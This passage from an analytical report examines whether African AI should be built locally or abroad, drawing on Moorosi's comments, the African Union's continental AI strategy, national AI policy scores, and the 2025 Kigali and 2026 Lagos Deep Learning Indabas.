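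Moorosi called this choice "prioritizing error". She could tolerate mistakes about events in downtown Nairobi, but mistakes about banking or health care could have serious consequences. The head of the South African company Lelapa AI has also called for small models that would need far fewer resources and that Africans would help design, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

MzansiLM's results support part of this view, because it did best on narrow tasks with plenty of examples and worst on general ones. But specialising did not make it accurate enough for a bank or clinic. Even after fine-tuning, it scored below 50 at finding names. A health adviser must also reason about unusual cases, where large models have a clear advantage.

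Moorosi also told CNN that AI should be accessible in every language, "even for languages that have one speaker", an aim that is harder to reconcile with small, focused models. Under the conditions she set out in Nairobi, a problem should be large before AI is worth the expense. Recording a language with one speaker can preserve it, but commercial and public developers are unlikely to find enough data or users for a useful model. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* noted that investment already favours a limited subset of African languages. Local development could therefore easily leave the smallest ones behind too.

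### What a good foreign-built model would settle

If a foreign company released a model that worked as well in isiXhosa as in English, the complaint about performance would no longer hold for isiXhosa. If the company did this mainly with better data, Moorosi's second claim would also fail for that language. Local developers would need a reason other than accuracy to build a competing model.

Control would remain a good reason to build AI in Africa, because a foreign company would still decide which languages to support, what to charge, when to withdraw the product and which mistakes mattered most. Moorosi told CNN that builders must know the cultures well enough "to understand the weight of these errors". A foreign company could hire such people, as Google had hired her in Accra, but its managers could overrule them.

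On the other hand, a parent with a sick child needs a correct answer more than a locally owned model. If the foreign model were clearly better, asking people to use a weaker local one would place the burden of independence on those who needed help. Local ownership would not guarantee good decisions either, since an African company or government could also ignore the people its system affects.

Adapting a foreign model is a compromise. Developers can download an open model, train it further on African data and keep using their version even if the company that released it changes its plans. They would still depend on that company, or another like it, for the next large model.

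Foreign companies can use African data in turn. The Gates Foundation gave African Next Voices $2.2 million, according to the BBC's *Lost in translation*. Project leaders Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare wrote in *African languages for AI* (2025) that Meta provided some support. Human Progress, quoting Nature, reported that the recordings will be open to any developer. Large companies are well placed to benefit first because they already have the computing power. The African Union warned in 2024 that data centres in Africa were meeting only 10 percent of demand.

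## The Kigali Indaba and African priorities in AI policy, 2025–2026

The seventh Deep Learning Indaba took place in Kigali, Rwanda, in August 2025. The journalist Abdullahi Tsanni wrote about it for MIT Technology Review that October and interviewed Moorosi. She had attended the AI policy panel that Tsanni described but was not a panellist.

Moorosi told Tsanni that many people at the Indaba see a job at a technology company or a doctoral place as the main prize, but she would rather see African ventures create openings. She wanted AI strategies to reflect African priorities such as labour protections, mineral rights and safeguards against exploitation, and hoped that African industries would adopt AI products built in Africa. Ventures can keep hiring only if somebody buys their products, and governments affect both hiring and sales through their laws and their own purchases.

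According to Tsanni, nearly 3,000 people applied to the Kigali event and the organisers accepted about 1,300. That 43 percent acceptance rate was almost the same as in 2018, although the number of applicants had more than doubled. In *Building Africa’s AI Future Together*, Afonja (2025), one of the event's general chairs, put attendance at 1,000, from 43 African countries.

The organisers have not explained the difference. Some of those accepted probably could not get a visa, time off or the money for a flight. The organisers may have allowed for this, because in July the Deep Learning Indaba (2025) was already announcing a gathering of 1,000. Tsanni also reported local IndabaX chapters in 50 countries, while the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) counted active chapters in 47 in its impact report for the year. The higher figure may include chapters that were inactive that year.

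### Labour, minerals and exploitation in the continental strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is the obvious place to look for Moorosi's priorities. The union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024. It has fifteen areas of action, from data centres to school curricula. Member states are responsible for turning it into national policy, so it does not directly bind employers or mining companies.

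The African Union lists job losses from automation among the risks of AI, and proposes retraining and a study of how AI will affect the labour market, especially for vulnerable groups. It mentions labour protections only once, when it suggests that governments look for legal gaps, which "may include labour protections for gig and platform workers". It sets no standard for pay, hours or collective bargaining.

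Those protections matter to AI because people produce many of the labels from which systems learn. A company can pay someone in Nairobi by the task to label photographs or sort hateful posts from harmless ones. A law on platform work could help workers who find these tasks through an online platform, but it might not help those who do the same tasks as employees of an outsourcing firm. AI can also change jobs outside the AI industry. Ashnah Kalemera of CIPESA, an African internet-policy organisation, warned in the Mozilla Foundation's *AI in Africa* that it could increase surveillance of workers and reduce their autonomy.

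The strategy counts natural resources among Africa's advantages and suggests semiconductor design as a possible niche for African companies, but it does not mention minerals or discuss who should profit from the raw materials in electronic equipment. Africa supplies 69 percent of the world's cobalt and 76 percent of its manganese but refines less than 5 percent of most critical minerals it produces, according to a conference programme from the UN Global Compact (2026). The continent captures less than 1 percent of the value of clean-energy manufacturing.

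Those last figures are about clean energy, and AI accounts for only part of the demand for such minerals. Cobalt goes into the batteries of phones and laptops whether or not they run AI. Governments also usually regulate mining through separate laws, so the omission does not prove that they have neglected the subject. But a government that negotiates over mines and data centres in separate ministries may miss a chance to bargain over them together, a problem that an AI strategy could have addressed.

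The African Union is most specific about exploitation when it discusses culture and data. It warns that AI systems could appropriate indigenous knowledge, "perpetuating cultural exploitation", and notes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans. It proposes public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, with instructions for making complaints. It also wants an independent ethics board to review plans for large new systems that could significantly affect African societies. These would be useful safeguards, but the board would have little power over a company that trains its model abroad and never applies for a review.

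Moorosi's criticism therefore holds completely for minerals and partly for labour. The African Union shares her concern about exploitation but leaves most of the remedies to governments.

### How much governments have carried out

The strategy covers 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for setting up institutions, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028. The preparations should be well advanced by the end of 2026, but it would be unfair to expect finished projects by then.

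An April 2025 press release carried by Future Media News (2025) described a five-year implementation plan under which the African Union was helping members build AI into their development plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Communique on artificial intelligence governance, peace and security* (2026) dates a continental communiqué on AI and security to 16 April 2026.

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) reviewed 20 countries as of October 2025 and scored each on twelve criteria, for a maximum of 24 points. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a few had attached a budget, laws or a system for monitoring progress. About 34 other African countries had released no AI policy. The four countries below were among the high scorers.

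| Country | Score out of 24 | Public money for AI | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | Projects listed without budget lines | No binding AI law |
| Ethiopia | 20 | 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for its AI institute | No clear targets or AI law |
| Kenya | 19 | 152 billion shillings (about $1.1 billion) by 2030 | AI bill still a draft, weak monitoring |
| Mauritius | 19 | 25 million rupees for AI in public services | No detailed monitoring, and an AI law only for investment advice |

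A government can score 20 without an AI law because it can earn points for many other things, including consultation, pilot projects and international partnerships. None of the twelve criteria is specifically about workers, minerals or exploitation. The criteria for law and ethics could cover some protections, but under another criterion governments earn credit for foreign AI investment, whatever its terms. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by attracting a data centre, without doing anything Moorosi asked for.

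Shehu and Onunwa also found that most governments relied on donors or on general technology budgets that they could easily divert. The African Union, by contrast, had written that AI development should "primarily rely on" African governments and companies, so that the continent would control its own capabilities.

### Where Indaba participants find work

Moorosi has attended the Indaba since it began, and her observation about jobs and doctorates is plausible. Testing it would require a survey of what participants want and where they end up working. The Indaba's impact report includes no figures on participants' jobs, but the organisers wrote that they planned to strengthen the path from participation to long-term outcomes and to measure more.

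Of the seven winners and runners-up in the Indaba's 2026 awards, six had African affiliations and one, the Ethiopian researcher Hellina Hailu Nigatu, was at Trinity College Dublin. This is weak evidence that talent is staying in Africa, because three of the four awards are only for people at African universities and the sample was bound to favour those who had not left.

The careers of two winners are closer to what Moorosi had in mind. Everlyn Chimoto of Kenya, who won the doctoral award, works at both Riara University and Lelapa AI, a South African language-technology company. Her thesis included a way of selecting training data that kept 92 percent of a system's performance with half the data, which is valuable to a company that cannot afford much computing power. Lelapa was the only company among the seven winners' affiliations, though that is to be expected of academic awards.

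Chad has 123 languages, but existing digital tools covered only two. Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou created his own opportunity by starting a project that has collected more than 68,000 transcribed recordings in 16 dialects of the Sara languages. He also founded the Chad AI Network, which has over 200 members. The members are not employees, so the network has not yet shown that such work can provide a living for many people.

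Researchers who leave Africa for a doctorate can still contribute to it and create opportunities there, which makes the contrast Moorosi drew less sharp. Nigatu's project on gender bias in translation paid seven Ethiopian women students to do research and gave them computing power and mentoring. Afonja chaired the Kigali Indaba while studying for a doctorate in Germany, and had co-founded a group that teaches AI in Lagos.

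### Who buys African-built AI

The African Union cited a count of more than 2,400 organisations working on AI innovation in Africa, 41 percent of them startups, but the count does not show how many of the startups have customers. The union called finance from Africa's private sector "insignificant". In 2018 Bohmert told Moorosi that large local companies were reluctant to buy from startups, and there is little evidence of how far this has changed.

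Pelonomi Moiloa, Lelapa AI's chief executive, gave a keynote on African startups at the 2023 Indaba, and the company now employs Chimoto, a researcher whom the Indaba has honoured. Investors or grants can pay a salary for a few years, but Lelapa could keep hiring without them only if it had regular sales to banks, phone companies or government departments. Chimoto's employment is therefore evidence for Moorosi's hope about jobs, but it doesn't settle whether her hope about industry will be met.

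Public bodies are the most visible early users. Ethiopia's AI institute, which reports to the prime minister, is developing tools for Ethiopian languages and a system to detect breast cancer. The country's courts are also testing an AI system. A hospital rota system from the company Amathambo AI came out of the Indaba's ideas competition. Afonja said it had improved efficiency and staff satisfaction but gave no figures.

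Governments could do more as customers. The African Union recommended standards for buying AI and procurement rules friendlier to innovation, which could help small local companies compete. Subsidies need careful design. Mauritius introduced a tax deduction of up to 150,000 rupees for startups and small businesses that invest in AI, but unless the rules favour local products, a shop in Port Louis could use it to buy American software.

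Businesses also have good reason to choose the better product wherever it comes from, so local companies have the best chance where local knowledge improves the result.

### What foreign employers and investors bring

The people Moorosi described are making a reasonable choice. The African Union gave worldwide demand for AI specialists as one reason the continent struggles to keep them. A foreign employer can often pay more than a local startup, and a graduate who supports relatives may not be able to wait for the local industry to grow. Doctoral programmes abroad also train people who could later supervise students in Africa, which was one of the aims of the Indaba's founders.

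Foreign money also pays for training on the continent. Google's charitable arm is paying to train 3,000 young Kenyans in AI, and Microsoft sponsored the Kigali Indaba. During the Indaba, the Canadian and British governments hosted a meeting to present African researchers and projects they had funded (IDRC, *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships*, 2025).

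Computing power is the hardest thing to replace. The African Union estimated that Africa had 15 percent of the world's people in 2023 but 1.8 percent of its large data centres, and most African universities and research institutes lacked powerful machines with modern graphics processors. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, pledged $1 billion for Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy. The pledge is about 130 times the yearly budget of Ethiopia's AI institute, and no African startup could match it, but it does not guarantee that the data centre will be built.

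The drawback, as with foreign-built models, is that the investor keeps control. Governments can negotiate some of the terms in advance, for instance by requiring cheap computing time for universities or decent conditions for contract workers. The better AI strategies Moorosi wants could make foreign investment more useful by helping governments negotiate such terms.

Google gave Moorosi a research job in Africa, and her later employer, DAIR, began with money from American foundations. Both let her work on African problems, though neither is the kind of African venture she hoped would create openings.

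### The 2026 Indaba in Lagos

The next Indaba took place at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos from 2 to 7 August 2026. Its theme was "Sovereign Intelligence", which the Deep Learning Indaba defined as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction. Moorosi had asked for something close to this in Kigali. Google was again a sponsor, and its researchers led several tutorials and workshops, according to Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026*.

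The keynote speakers included Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Catherine Nakalembe of the University of Maryland and Margaret Mitchell of the American AI company Hugging Face. One researcher who attended, dsup (2026), described meeting David Adelani as a highlight in *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 reflection*. Adelani works on tests of AI in African languages at McGill University in Canada. The researcher was building a mathematics benchmark for South African languages and had cited Adelani's work throughout a literature review.

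Brand Times' *Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026) does not list Moorosi among the speakers, and there is no evidence that she spoke in Lagos.
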